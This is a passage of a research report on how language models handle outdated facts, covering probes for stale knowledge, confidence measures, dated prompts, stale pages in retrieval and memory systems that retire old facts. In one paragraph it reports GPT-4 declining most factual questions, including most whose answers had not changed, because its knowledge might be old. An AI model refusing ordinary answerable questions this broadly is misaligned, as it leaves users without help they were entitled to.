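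The proportion would probably be higher for famous posts. Heads of state had the highest conflict rates in every model, between 7% and 24%, and chief executives came next in the larger models. A conflict can occur only if the model has learned both names, and more people write about a president than about a football coach.

### What patching and steering show

Hossain and colleagues used activation patching to see where in the model the date takes effect. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 28 in the Qwen models and 32 in the other two. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations, which the next layer takes as input.

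The researchers first ran a model on the dated question and saved the last token's activations at one layer. Then they ran it on the undated question, replaced the last token's activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers run. If the newer name now scored higher than the older one, the saved activations were enough to change the answer. They repeated this for every layer. Replacing the activations at the best layer reversed 72–85% of the conflicts, and that layer was always among the model's upper layers.

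They conclude that an identifiable band of layers causes the preference. Patching the same token in the early layers did almost nothing, which is why I don't read the result more narrowly.

 

Even so, such a result is easiest to get in the upper layers. By then the last token's activations hold nearly everything the model will use to predict the next word, so overwriting them is close to copying the dated run's answer. In Llama, overwriting worked best at the last layer. The experiment shows by which layer the date has taken effect at that position, but it is weaker evidence of where the model stores its preference for the old name.

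In a second experiment, the researchers used steering. They averaged the difference between the dated and undated activations over many conflicts to get a direction, then added a multiple of it to the activations of an undated question. This reversed 29–62% of the conflicts, compared with 18–31% for a random direction of the same length. The gap is large for the two Qwen models (62% against 18% for the bigger one) but small for Mistral (29% against 24%) and Llama (38% against 31%), so the evidence that the effect depends on the specific direction is much weaker for those two models.

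If a push in a random direction reverses a fifth or more of the conflicts, the older name must lead by very little in many of them. That would also explain why "In 2022:" and "As of 2022" give different results.

### Whether the amount of old text explains it

The obvious explanation for the older name's lead is that it appears more often in the training text. A chief executive who served from 2010 to 2021 has eleven years of articles, and the successor may have two. Hossain and colleagues mention this explanation but test it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families. They do not count how often each name appears.

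Their indirect evidence is mixed. In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for posts that got a new holder in 2020 and 2021. Llama, which has a later cutoff, also had many conflicts for changes from 2022 to 2024. This fits the explanation that recent successors have not had time to be mentioned as often as their predecessors in the training text, but models could also learn recent changes weakly for other reasons.

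The researchers also point out that Mistral and Llama share 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models share only 38 despite having the same training data. They take this as a hint that the recency of the data matters more than the model's family. But Mistral and Llama have many more conflicts overall. If each model's conflicts fell at random among the 8,734 records common to all four, Mistral and Llama would share about 38 and the Qwen models about 8. Both pairs therefore share about five times as many conflicts as expected by chance, so the comparison doesn't support either explanation over the other.

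A direct test would be to count the documents in an open training corpus that name each holder, or to train models on text in which the experimenters control the proportions of such documents. *Dated Data* showed that this kind of counting is possible for Wikipedia pages.

Training also leaves traces other than frequency. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2026) found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's activations whether it had learned something early or late in training, with about 90% accuracy. After further training, the model itself could report the stage with about 80% accuracy. Differences in the model's confidence did not seem to account for this. In principle, then, a model has some information it could use to favour what it learned last. But the order of training is not the order of events, so a 2019 staff page that appears late in training would look recent.

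### A probe for changes after the cutoff

When someone new takes over a post after a model's training ends, the model has never seen the right answer to who holds it. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's activations still contain a sign that its answer is out of date.

The researchers wrote 3,511 queries about 1,342 Wikidata facts, mostly of the form "who held this post in this year", and put them to six conversational models. A query counts as changed for a model if the correct answer is someone who took office after that model's cutoff. The same query can therefore be changed for Llama-2, whose cutoff is September 2022, and unchanged for Llama-3.1, whose cutoff is December 2023. They then sorted the answers into five main states.

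| State | Did the right holder start after the cutoff? | Whom the model names |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The person in office at the cutoff |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had already left by the cutoff |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list of holders |

The fourth row combines both failures. The newest holder came too late for the model to learn, and the model also failed to name the latest holder it could have learned. This was common. The six models together gave 454 stale recalls and 396 obsolete-current answers, so more than half of the outdated answers were older than the cutoff required. Invented names were even more common. Llama-2 alone gave 864 of them, compared with 355 outdated names. Larger models would presumably invent fewer.

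The detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation value by a weight, adds up the products, and predicts a change if the total is high enough. The researchers fitted the weights on queries with known labels and tested the probe on facts it had not seen. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector.

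A probe could score well just by recognising late years such as 2025, because every query names a year and a change after the cutoff can only affect queries about later years. Elbadry and colleagues therefore tested the probe only on queries about years after the cutoff, and the AUROC fell from 0.94–0.98 to 0.83–0.95. The best layer for the probe also moved in five of the six models, by 23 layers in one case, which suggests that the uncontrolled probe had partly relied on the year. The year may still help somewhat in the restricted test, because a post has had more time to change by 2026 than by 2024.

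The paper's current abstract gives 0.80–0.93 for the probe and 0.49–0.56 for earlier methods. The detailed results here come from an earlier version, which gives 0.83–0.95 and 0.49–0.57. The difference does not affect the conclusions.

### Confidence is a poor sign of staleness

The earlier methods in that comparison mostly measure a model's uncertainty. A common measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

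Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for stale recalls and 2.93 for confabulations. At the researchers' chosen threshold, a screen for high entropy missed 55% of stale recalls on average, ranging from 37% to 72% across models. About 31% of stale recalls were given with more confidence than the median correct answer.

On these figures, confidence carries some information about staleness. If it carried none, 50% of the stale answers would be more confident than the median correct one. The near-chance AUROCs make confidence look less informative, probably because the unchanged queries in the test include many that the model answered with an invented name. The model rightly had low confidence in those answers. Uncertainty methods are designed to detect wrong answers, but a test for change counts it against them when they flag a wrong answer about an unchanged post.

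A screen that misses half of the stale answers still gives little protection to someone deciding whether to trust a name. Asking the model repeatedly does not help either. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing, scored 0.54, because a model that has learned an outdated name well gives it every time.

Elbadry and colleagues argue that the failure is built in. The direction their probe reads is almost perpendicular to the directions that predict correctness and uncertainty, and removing ten uncertainty directions from the activations changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.007. A model can firmly retrieve the names of both a company's former chief executive and its current one, so how firmly it retrieves a name cannot distinguish between them.

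### How a model could carry a sign of a change it never saw

No training procedure can give a model whose data ended in 2025 information about an unannounced event of 2026. If a probe predicts such events well, it must be using something other than information about the events themselves.

This may be partly because the model did see some of the changes. The labels rely on reported cutoffs, which *LLMLagBench* found can be months earlier or later than the point where a model's knowledge actually stops. Other changes are public in advance, such as when a country has an election scheduled for the autumn or a chief executive has announced a retirement date.

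The probe may also detect expected turnover. Activations can easily reflect what kind of post a question concerns, how often its holder has changed and how long the last known holder had been there. All of this information was available before the cutoff and helps to predict what happened afterwards.

Suppose half the posts in a test have a mean tenure of 2 years and half have one of 10 years, with departures equally likely in every month. Two years after the cutoff, 63% of the short-tenure posts and 18% of the long-tenure ones would have a new holder. A detector given only the type of post would reach an AUROC of 0.73. Real posts vary more than this and elections have fixed dates, so a detector based on turnover alone could score higher, but whether it could reach 0.83–0.95 is an open question.

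Elbadry and colleagues report two results against explanations of this sort. In one, the probe gave high scores to stale recalls and low scores to anachronisms, where the model names a past holder of a post that has not changed hands since the cutoff. The model names a past holder in both cases, so the probe is not merely detecting former office holders. It could still be detecting how often a post changes hands, because a post that rarely does would then get a low score whatever name the model gave.

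They also compared pairs of models with different training cutoffs. They asked both models identically worded questions about posts whose holder changed between the two cutoffs, and scored each model with its own probe. In seven pairs, the model with the earlier cutoff scored higher 97.5–99.8% of the time. Because the wording was identical, the researchers conclude that the probe responds to each model's knowledge.

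However, the two probes were trained on different labels. Llama-2's labels count anyone who took office after September 2022 as new, while Mistral's use a date one year later. The probes could disagree about a question on 2023 only because they were trained to treat different years as late. Running the same comparison on posts whose holder did not change between the cutoffs would help test this. If the earlier model's probe also scored higher on those, the gap would come from the probes' training and not from the models' knowledge.

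The steering results also point to turnover. Removing the direction from the activations changed none of 300 answers in Llama-2 and fewer than a tenth in the other models tested, so the models hardly use it when they answer. Adding it lowered the score of the outdated name and usually raised that of the current holder, but it had similar effects on other kinds of answer. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness itself. A post that often changes hands has many competing former holders and is also more likely to have changed hands again.

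A probe that detects how often a post changes hands could still be useful for signalling when to look something up, but it would miss unexpected changes. It would not have flagged Demis Hassabis's post before he stepped down as head of DeepMind in August 2026, because he had held it for sixteen years.

### Why another detector failed

Hossain and colleagues also trained a linear probe, which performed close to chance. The two studies share three model families, though in different versions.

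| Model family | AUROC for a newer fact that loses (Hossain and colleagues) | AUROC for a change after the cutoff (Elbadry and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The results are compatible because the probes have different tasks. Elbadry and colleagues use theirs to separate posts that changed from posts that did not. In the benchmark of Hossain and colleagues, every post changed, so knowing that a post changes often is little help. The probe there has to find the 2–7% of posts for which the model ranks the newer name second.

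Their probe's mistakes suggest that it relied on the type of post anyway. At the main threshold, Mistral's probe flagged 146 of 1,337 test records, including 16 of the 71 real conflicts. It wrongly flagged 29% of the heads of state and 26% of the chief executives that had no conflict, compared with 6–13% for the other posts. Conflicts are most common in those two posts, so the probe had apparently learned the average rate for each post and could not tell individual cases apart.

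The way researchers split their data into training and test sets also affects the scores. Hossain and colleagues first let records about the same organisation or country fall on both sides of the split, and the AUROC was 0.03–0.13 higher than when they kept each subject on one side. Elbadry and colleagues split by fact, which may allow the same country to appear on both sides with different posts. That could inflate their figures somewhat, but hardly by enough to explain a gap of about 0.3.

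### Estimating how long a fact lasts

If expected turnover explains much of the probes' success, it can also be estimated directly, without reading activations. Zhang and Choi (2023) proposed this in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, before either probe existed. They trained a small language model to predict how long a statement stays true, using dated facts from Wikidata and durations mentioned in news text. On a set of real search questions, the best version predicted 65% of the durations to within three years, compared with 11% for guessing the average duration every time.

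They then lowered a question-answering model's confidence according to the age of its knowledge:

adjusted confidence = original confidence × P(duration ≥ knowledge age)

Suppose a model names a chief executive with a confidence of 0.9, and its knowledge of the company is 18 months old. The duration model gives a 10% chance that a chief executive's term lasts one year and a 30% chance each that it lasts three, five or ten years. The probability that the term lasts at least 18 months is therefore 0.9, and the adjusted confidence is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

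That is too high if the person had already served for four years when the training data ended. Only terms of five and ten years are then still possible, with equal probability, and the five-year term would have ended six months ago. The confidence should be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their rule leaves out the start date. (Under the constant departure rate used earlier for tenures it would make no difference, since a long-serving executive is then no more likely to leave than a new one.)

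The rule fits headcounts less well. A company may have exactly 300 employees for only a week, so the rule would reduce confidence in every headcount to nothing. A more useful test is how long the figure stays close enough. A firm that grows by 10% a year stays within 10% of a remembered figure for a year, while a company growing as fast as Anthropic does so for about five weeks. If the user only needs to be right within a factor of two, the figure lasts more than seven years for the slower firm and eight and a half months for the faster one. Knowledge that is 18 months old is then good enough for the slower firm but too old for the faster one.

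For headcounts, giving a range is more useful than lowering confidence. If a company is known to be growing fast and the assistant's figure of 300 employees is 18 months old, the assistant could say the number is now probably between 300 and 1,300 and ask the user for the current one. The method doesn't apply to norms, because no database could supply how long they last.

Zhang and Choi tested their duration rule on 322 questions, 48% of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. A model with knowledge from 2018 fell from 36% correct to 17%. Its stated confidence was off by 0.27 on average, and the rule reduced this error to 0.13. Much of the gain came from lowering confidence in general. Subtracting the same amount from the confidence in every answer reduced the error to 0.18, although they needed the duration model to choose that amount. The rule also did not improve how well confidence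 separated right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC stayed at 0.77.

They compared it with GPT-4, which in 2023 often declined such questions because its knowledge might be too old. GPT-4 declined 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. Users learn very little from a warning that appears on nearly every question, but a duration at least gives them a reason to worry about one answer more than another.

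Later work has mostly used the idea to decide where an answer should come from. Pinninti, Kamila and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Switching to Mitigate Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, train a switch that predicts whether text is obsolete and chooses between a large model without recent information and a smaller one fine-tuned on recent text. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar investigate whether a fact's changeability can help a model choose between its own memory and a document that contradicts it. Zhang and Choi had already tried something similar, with modest results. Searching an updated Wikipedia only when a change was at least 50% likely gave 20.5% correct answers, against 19.6% for always searching, a difference of about three questions. The selective method searched for fewer than half of the questions.

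### What a user can apply without the weights

Most people use a model through a website or an employer's software and see only its text, so they cannot use the methods with the best results.

| Method | What it requires | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and steering | The weights, and both the old and the new name | Whether a newer fact in the model can displace the older one |
| Drift probe | The activations, and labelled examples for that model | Posts that have probably changed since the cutoff |
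| Entropy | Token probabilities, which some services provide | Invented answers, and some stale ones |
| Repeated questions | Any assistant | Invented answers that vary |
| The same question with and without a date | Any assistant | A newer fact that the model holds but does not give |
| Duration estimate | The approximate age of the model's knowledge, and typical tenures | Answers that are likely to have changed |

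Because a provider has the model's weights, it could run a drift probe on every question and search the web when the score is high. It would need to fit a new probe for each model. Neither study tests a probe on a large current assistant, or on the private facts that an employer's staff ask about.

A new hire who wants to know which vice-president signs contracts can ask the assistant twice, once plainly and once with "as of November 2026" at the start. If the names differ, the assistant has probably either learned both an older and a newer answer or invented a change because the date suggested one, and either is a reason to check. If the names match, that is weak reassurance, because in Llama-3.1-8B a date changed the outcome in only about one in seven of the cases where the older name had won.

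A duration estimate can also indicate that an appointment may have been made after the cutoff, which the two questions cannot detect. It requires only a rough idea of how long vice-presidents at the company stay and how old the assistant's knowledge is.

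## Experiments with current and outdated documents

Retrieval can give a model information from after its training cutoff, but it can also bring in documents that are older than the model's own knowledge.

In the earlier example of the new hire with the $40,000 supplier contract, suppose the vice-president of operations approved such contracts until August 2026, and a new head of procurement has approved them since. The firm's wiki has a page for each arrangement, because whoever wrote the new page left the old one online.

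### How an old page reaches the prompt

Before anyone asks a question, the retrieval software splits the firm's documents into short passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the new hire types "Who approves a $40,000 supplier contract?", the software converts the question in the same way and compares its list q with the list d of each passage:

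similarity = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) ÷ (length of q × length of d)

This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and usually much lower when the texts are unrelated. Many systems also run a keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question. The software ranks the passages and copies the best few into the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

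None of these steps uses a date. The two wiki pages differ only in one job title, so they get nearly the same score. If the new hire asks "Does the vice-president of operations approve this?", the old page will probably rank higher because it contains that title.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared 98 pairs of statements. Pairs that contradicted each other, such as two port numbers for the same server, had an average similarity of 0.81. Pairs with the same meaning in different words averaged 0.80. Changing one number leaves more of a sentence intact than rephrasing it does, so the software can't use high similarity to determine whether a new statement repeats an old one or corrects it.

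Only 22 of those pairs were contradictions, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) took 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a person's employer or an organisation's chair, stored every version as a separate statement, and asked for the current one. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, cosine similarity ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time, and keyword search did so 59% of the time. The facts had 2.1 values on average, so picking a version at random would have worked about as well.

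### What an outdated document does to a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested what happens when a language model receives an outdated document instead of the current one. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For each case they wrote a question and two short documents in the same format, one with the old recommendation and one with the new.

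Twelve models first answered the medical questions without any document. They got 88–100% right when the reversal was long established but only 61–90% when it was recent. To measure the effect of an outdated document, the researchers then took the questions each model had answered correctly on its own and recorded the share it got wrong when given the document. They call this share the poisoning rate. The table gives it for two small open models on medical questions.

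| What the prompt added to the outdated recommendation | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its year | 37% | 30% |
| Its year and the words "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Its year and an instruction to follow it | 75% | 66% |
| All of these | 76% | 66% |

The instruction was to prefer the document over the model's prior knowledge. A company might well give its assistant a similar instruction, because the purpose of retrieval is to answer from company documents. When the search finds only the old page, a model that answers from it is following the developer's instruction, so the error comes partly from that instruction.

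Across four open models and all four subjects, the poisoning rate ranged from 17% to 91%. Those runs used both the instruction and the false "most current" label, so the results are close to the worst case. Platform policies resemble company rules more than medicine does. On policy questions, with only the year in the prompt, the rate was 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are rough because each rests on fewer than 50 questions and the automatic marker agreed with human judges on only 84% of policy answers.

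A stronger model is not necessarily safer. GPT-5.5 could answer nearly all the medical questions correctly, but when given one outdated document, it got 74 of those 83 questions wrong. On platform policies, the same happened with 2 of the 15 questions it had answered correctly.

A model can't correctly state a private firm's approval rules from its training alone, so it would probably follow the old wiki page even more often. In a separate test of outdated passages, *HoH* (2025) found that giving a model an old page can be worse than giving it none.

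When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical document with the current one, six open models each answered 86 or 87 of the 87 questions correctly. Real pages are longer and less direct than the one-line recommendations in this test, but the result suggests that finding the right page matters more than getting the model to use it.

### A date and an end date

The researchers also tested whether a model can tell from dates that a document no longer applies. For 50 reversals, they kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the stated date of the question. A model should give the old answer if that date is before the reversal and the new answer if it is after.

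When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When it also stated when the old document had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47 to 50, depending on the format. The small models improved much less.

If a prompt contains a page from 2024 and a question from 2026, but doesn't say that the rule changed in between, the model has to know about the change already. If the page gives the date the rule ended, the model only has to compare two dates. A firm can therefore help its assistant by writing "replaced on 1 September 2026" on the old page, as long as somebody remembers to do it.

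Asking a model whether a document is out of date is unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen2.5-7B answered "uncertain" for 76 of the outdated ones. Even when a model had flagged a document as out of date, most of its answers were wrong if the prompt told it to follow that document.

### Retiring the old fact automatically

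Few firms label every outdated page, so researchers have tried to automate this. Yadav's system, MemStrata, stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example "supplier contracts", "approver" and "vice-president of operations". If a new fact has the same subject and relation but a different object, the program records that the old fact's period of validity has ended and links it to its replacement. It does this with ordinary code, without calling a language model. Searches then skip the old fact, but it stays in the store for questions about the past.

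Yadav tested this on 90 changes in software projects, such as a timeout that rose from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. The old and new statements differed only in the changed value. In an earlier version of the test, outdated statements carried the label "[OUTDATED]". Removing the label lowered accuracy by 14 points for one retrieval system and 18 points for a similarity-based memory, both of which had been relying on it. MemStrata's accuracy fell by only 4 points.

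Without labels, MemStrata answered 95–100% of the questions correctly, compared with 20–47% for plain retrieval with or without a language model to re-rank the results. It took about 2.1 seconds to find passages, the same as plain retrieval, while the systems that used a language model to re-rank or verify passages took 16–18 seconds. On facts that had not changed, it did about as well as plain retrieval.

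Plain retrieval was less accurate partly because it often left questions unanswered. On the 20 changed settings, it produced only six answers, five of them right. When Yadav required an answer every time, plain retrieval got 63–85% right across the four sets of questions and gave the outdated value in 15–40% of cases. MemStrata got 93–100% right and gave almost no outdated values.

Yadav sells the product and ran these tests on short template sentences. The program extracted usable facts from 97% of cases on the templates, but from only about 44% on messier text. It also treats whatever arrives last as the newest. If someone uploaded an organisation chart from 2024 next week, the program would replace the current reporting lines with the old ones. If two people held a post jointly, the second name would replace the first.

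### What each remedy costs

*StaleBench* compares several remedies on the same facts. The simplest takes the best matches and puts the most recent first. Two others overwrite old statements, but differ in how the program decides that two statements are about the same thing. Two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, then answered from the top five statements, with and without the year shown beside each.

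| Remedy | Current version ranked first | Correct answers, no years shown (Qwen / GLM) | Correct answers, years shown (Qwen / GLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 56% / 61% | 96% / 96% |
| Sort the best matches by date | 93% | 33% / 68% | 96% / 94% |
| Overwrite if the text is similar | 86% | 87% / 87% | 93% / 91% |
| Overwrite if the full name matches | 97% | 98% / 97% | 98% / 97% |

Sorting by date doubled the share of questions for which the current version came first, but it lowered Qwen's score by 23 points. The old version was still in the prompt, lower down. When Murshed reversed the order of the same statements, sorting raised Qwen's score by 14 points instead, so a statement's position apparently affected the answer more than its content did. A company that checks only whether its search puts the right page first would not notice that the answers had got worse.

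Showing the years took almost no extra work and was about as effective as overwriting. This result also weakens Yadav's claim that ordinary retrieval cannot avoid stale answers, because his test of it included no dates. But StaleBench's statements are single sentences that differ mainly in one value. In the Vietnamese test, dating the old and new passages helped only slightly.

Dates also have to be right. Ahmed and colleagues tried a ranking that scored each document as

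0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing something older

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. In a collection from 2016 to 2026, a page from 2024 would lose 0.1 points to one from 2026, so it would need a similarity 0.2 higher to win. With correct dates, this lowered poisoning by 5 to 10 points, but 53–61% remained. With wrong dates, the ranking never chose the current document. Office files easily get wrong dates, for instance when a firm moves its wiki to new software and every page takes the date of the move.

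Overwriting depends on recognising that two statements concern the same person or team. In the table above, every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, full-name matching put the current version first only 17% of the time, down from 97%. The rate for overwriting similar text fell from 86% to 51%. Matching names approximately, in both the question and the stored statements, put the current version first 83% of the time. Matching would probably be harder still in a firm that calls the same team "Procurement" in one memo and "the purchasing team" in the next, since the names share no words.

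Memory software already on sale varies in how well it handles outdated facts. Murshed tested several systems on 150 facts. One of them, Graphiti, correctly marked most outdated facts as invalid but ignored the marks when searching. As installed, it ranked the current version of a fact first for 35% of questions, which rose to 83% when Murshed made the search use the marks. A rebuilt version of another method, ERASE, uses a language model to edit related facts whenever a new one arrives. With GLM-4.6, it led to 98% correct answers, but with the smaller Qwen model, every version of 13% of the facts disappeared from the search results.

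Another drawback of deleting old versions is that companies sometimes need them. *Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) cites audits and investigations of past incidents, and proposes suppressing old knowledge in a way that people can undo. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) goes further and keeps every document whole. If a question gives a date, the system ignores documents written after that date, and the model chooses among the rest.

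Mem++ was tested on 73 questions about a fictional organisation, using 443 dated documents that cover 18 months. On questions about replaced decisions, Mem++ scored 68 out of 100 and ordinary retrieval 66, while Mem0 and Zep, two systems that store extracted facts, scored 41 and 31. With so few questions, the two-point difference is too small to show that Mem++ is better than ordinary retrieval. The much lower scores of Mem0 and Zep suggest that extracting facts loses conditions and reasons that may be needed to answer later questions. StaleBench can't show this loss because its statements have no conditions.

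### A shared memory for company rules

A company's rules change, as its office holders do, but each rule also has conditions and exceptions. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues propose a single store of rules for all the AI agents a company uses. They work at SAP Signavio, which makes business process management software.

The system takes rules from policies and manuals and stores each one as a "process atom". An atom contains a name, a link to the source document, the conditions under which the rule applies, the required action and the reason for it. A program checks new atoms against stored ones for duplicates and conflicts, and a human expert approves or rejects the changes. If the finance department lowers the permitted mismatch on an invoice from €250 to €100, someone changes one atom and every agent should apply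 the new limit.

In a small proof of concept, agents handled ten purchase requests, four times each, under eleven rules in nine invented documents. Without documents, the agents acted correctly 30% of the time. Ordinary retrieval raised this to 70% for GPT-4.1 and 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shared memory raised it to 88% and 95%.

One of the retrieval errors could easily affect the new hire. An employee asked for notebooks without giving a cost centre, and the agent placed the order although the firm required a cost centre for every purchase. The search missed that rule because it was in a finance policy that has little in common with a request for notebooks, so the rule never reached the prompt even though it was current.

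The lead over retrieval is only six or seven runs out of 40, and repeated runs of the same request are not independent. Kirchdorfer and colleagues also didn't test putting all nine documents in the prompt, because that would be unrealistic for a large company. Most importantly for this report, no rule changed during the test. The memory depends on people to notice changes and approve them promptly if it is to keep agents up to date, and the experiment didn't examine whether they would.

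### Staff directories and personnel records

For names and reporting lines, a firm can avoid most of these problems by connecting its assistant to the staff directory, which normally holds one current entry per person. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes one such assistant, which is instructed to send questions about the organisation and direct reports to a company knowledge tool. The closest published evaluations do not measure how well such a connection works.

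*ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) tests whether models answer correctly from employee records while respecting access rules. Employees may see their own data, which is otherwise open only to their supervisor and the human resources department. The test checks each answer against the record supplied, but not whether that record is current. In practice, an assistant that relies on last year's reporting lines could break the access rules by showing someone's salary to a former manager.

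*LLM-Powered Knowledge Graphs for Enterprise Intelligence and Analytics* (2025) reports on a company assistant that, among other tasks, suggested colleagues with particular expertise. A six-month evaluation scored the suggestions by user feedback. This feedback would not show that a suggested expert had left the company unless a user tried to contact them and reported it.

*ENTLORE* (Zheng, Wu and Liu, 2026) used 2,341 anonymised documents from a real company and 907 questions. Some questions asked about relations that no document states. For example, one report mentions that an engineer worked on a module, and other documents show that the module belongs to a project, but none says the engineer worked on the project. Even when given all the right documents, eight models got 30% of these questions wrong on average, compared with 13% of questions about facts that a single document states.

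The researchers took the correct answers from the company's own organisational tables, which they withheld from the models. A model with access to those tables could presumably look up many of the missing relations, but the study didn't test this. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with about 500,000 invented company documents, including near-duplicates and conflicting ones. It also covers documents rather than live directories, so a firm that wants to know how its assistant uses a live directory will have to run its own test.

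### Checking one piece of advice

A user can apply some of these results to a single request. Suppose the new hire's firm now has 1,320 employees, the model's training data may describe it as having 300, and nobody can find a written rule for supplier contracts. The new hire could write:

> As of 20 November 2026, how should I get a $40,000 supplier contract approved? We have 1,320 employees (personnel system, 16 November 2026). I report to a team manager, who reports to the director of customer support, who reports to the vice-president of operations. These reporting lines replaced the old ones on 1 September 2026. Before you advise me, list everything you are assuming about the company.

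The full procedure has five steps, and the evidence for them varies.

1. Supply a dated headcount and the current reporting lines, and leave the old chart out. If the assistant can find the old chart anyway, state when it stopped applying. Experiments support this step, though they used medical advice, laws and similar material instead of organisation charts.

2. Put the date at the start of the question. Experiments support this for facts that the model learned in training, as in the Vietnamese test.

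3. Ask the model to list its assumptions about the organisation. This is reasonable practice without a test behind it. The list might include a legal team that reviews contracts, or a limit above which a director can't sign. It may also leave out an assumption that affected the advice.

4. Check the list against a current record, such as the staff directory, or ask a person who would know. This too is untested as a way to improve advice. If time is short, check names before the number of layers, because names go out of date sooner. An old note can't reveal that something has replaced it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) builds this into a test of AI agents: a note reads the same whether or not a newer record exists, and the agent sees the newer record only if it spends one of its limited checks on that note.

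5. Ask again with a different headcount, here 300, and keep everything else the same. This is also untested. Use a new conversation with the memory feature switched off, since the assistant may otherwise carry over the first figure. According to *Supersede* (2026), the memory features of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rewrite stored facts in the background to keep them current, but the companies have released no benchmark for them.

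The question needs to be asked several times at each headcount, because a model's answers vary even when nothing important has changed. If the model sends the new hire to procurement in all three answers for 1,320 employees and in none of the three for 300, the headcount probably affects the advice. The new hire should then check the figure before following the advice.

If the advice stays the same, the headcount may be irrelevant to the question, or the model may give every company the same advice. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina tested leading models on strategic decisions in thousands of simulations. Levina writes on her university's website that the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost regardless of context. *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary of the study from the University of Duisburg-Essen, adds that detailed descriptions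 of the company reduced this bias only modestly.

Other advice does change with context. In *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), models' answers about sustainability changed substantially when they were told what kind of culture an organisation had. Neither study varied the headcount in a question about approvals. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) notes that existing tests of strategic advice mostly lack a hierarchy of roles.

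To help separate the two explanations, the new hire could ask the same question about a firm of 12 people, leaving out the reporting lines because they would make no sense at that size. If the model still recommends a procurement review and a vice-president's signature, the headcount isn't affecting its advice, and a more recent figure won't improve it.

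## Experiments with retraining and editing the model

A document in the prompt helps with only one conversation, and the software has to find it again for the next. Putting newer information in the model's weights would make it available to every user without a search. Researchers have tried to do this by training a finished model further on recent text (continued pretraining), by training it to answer as of a chosen year (temporal alignment), and by changing weights to update a single fact (knowledge editing).

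### Recent text and recent answers

In 2021 Luu and colleagues tested continued pretraining as a remedy for the decay they had measured in GPT-2 classifiers. Their eight tasks used tweets, scientific articles, news and restaurant reviews. For every training period t′ and test period t, they compared the score S(t′→t) with the score of a model trained on the test period itself:

D = −(S(t′→t) − S(t→t)) × sign(t′ − t)

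D is negative when older training data lowers the score and positive when newer data does, so a line through the values of D slopes upwards if mismatch lowers the score in both directions. The slope, averaged over test periods, is the number of points lost per period of mismatch. It was 7.7 for identifying a politician's party from a tweet and 0.3 for predicting a restaurant rating.

The party classifier trained on labelled examples from 2015 had an F1 score of 48.4 on tweets from 2020. Training the model on unlabelled 2020 tweets before training it on the labelled examples raised this to 50.8. Using labelled examples from 2020 instead, without the further training, raised it to 78.0. On one task with scientific articles, further training helped by more than 9 points, but text from 1980–1999 helped almost as much as text from 2010–2016.

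A labelled example would pair the new hire's question, "who has to approve this?", with today's correct answer. Memos written since a reorganisation are closer to unlabelled text. The comparison is loose because an assistant can answer questions directly from facts it has read, which these classifiers didn't have to do.

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested facts more directly in *TemporalWiki*. They updated GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) with monthly copies of Wikipedia from late 2021. A full copy had about 4.6 billion tokens, but the sentences that were new or changed since the previous month had only about 350 million. The researchers then measured perplexity, where lower is better, on changed and unchanged facts from Wikidata. Each update has its own test facts, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

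| Training text | Hours per update | Changed facts, first update | Unchanged facts, first update | Changed facts, fourth update | Unchanged facts, fourth update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 365 | 386 | 452 | 357 |
| Full copy | 24 | 360 | 379 | 435 | 381 |
| Differences | 2.5 | 284 | 409 | 365 | 392 |
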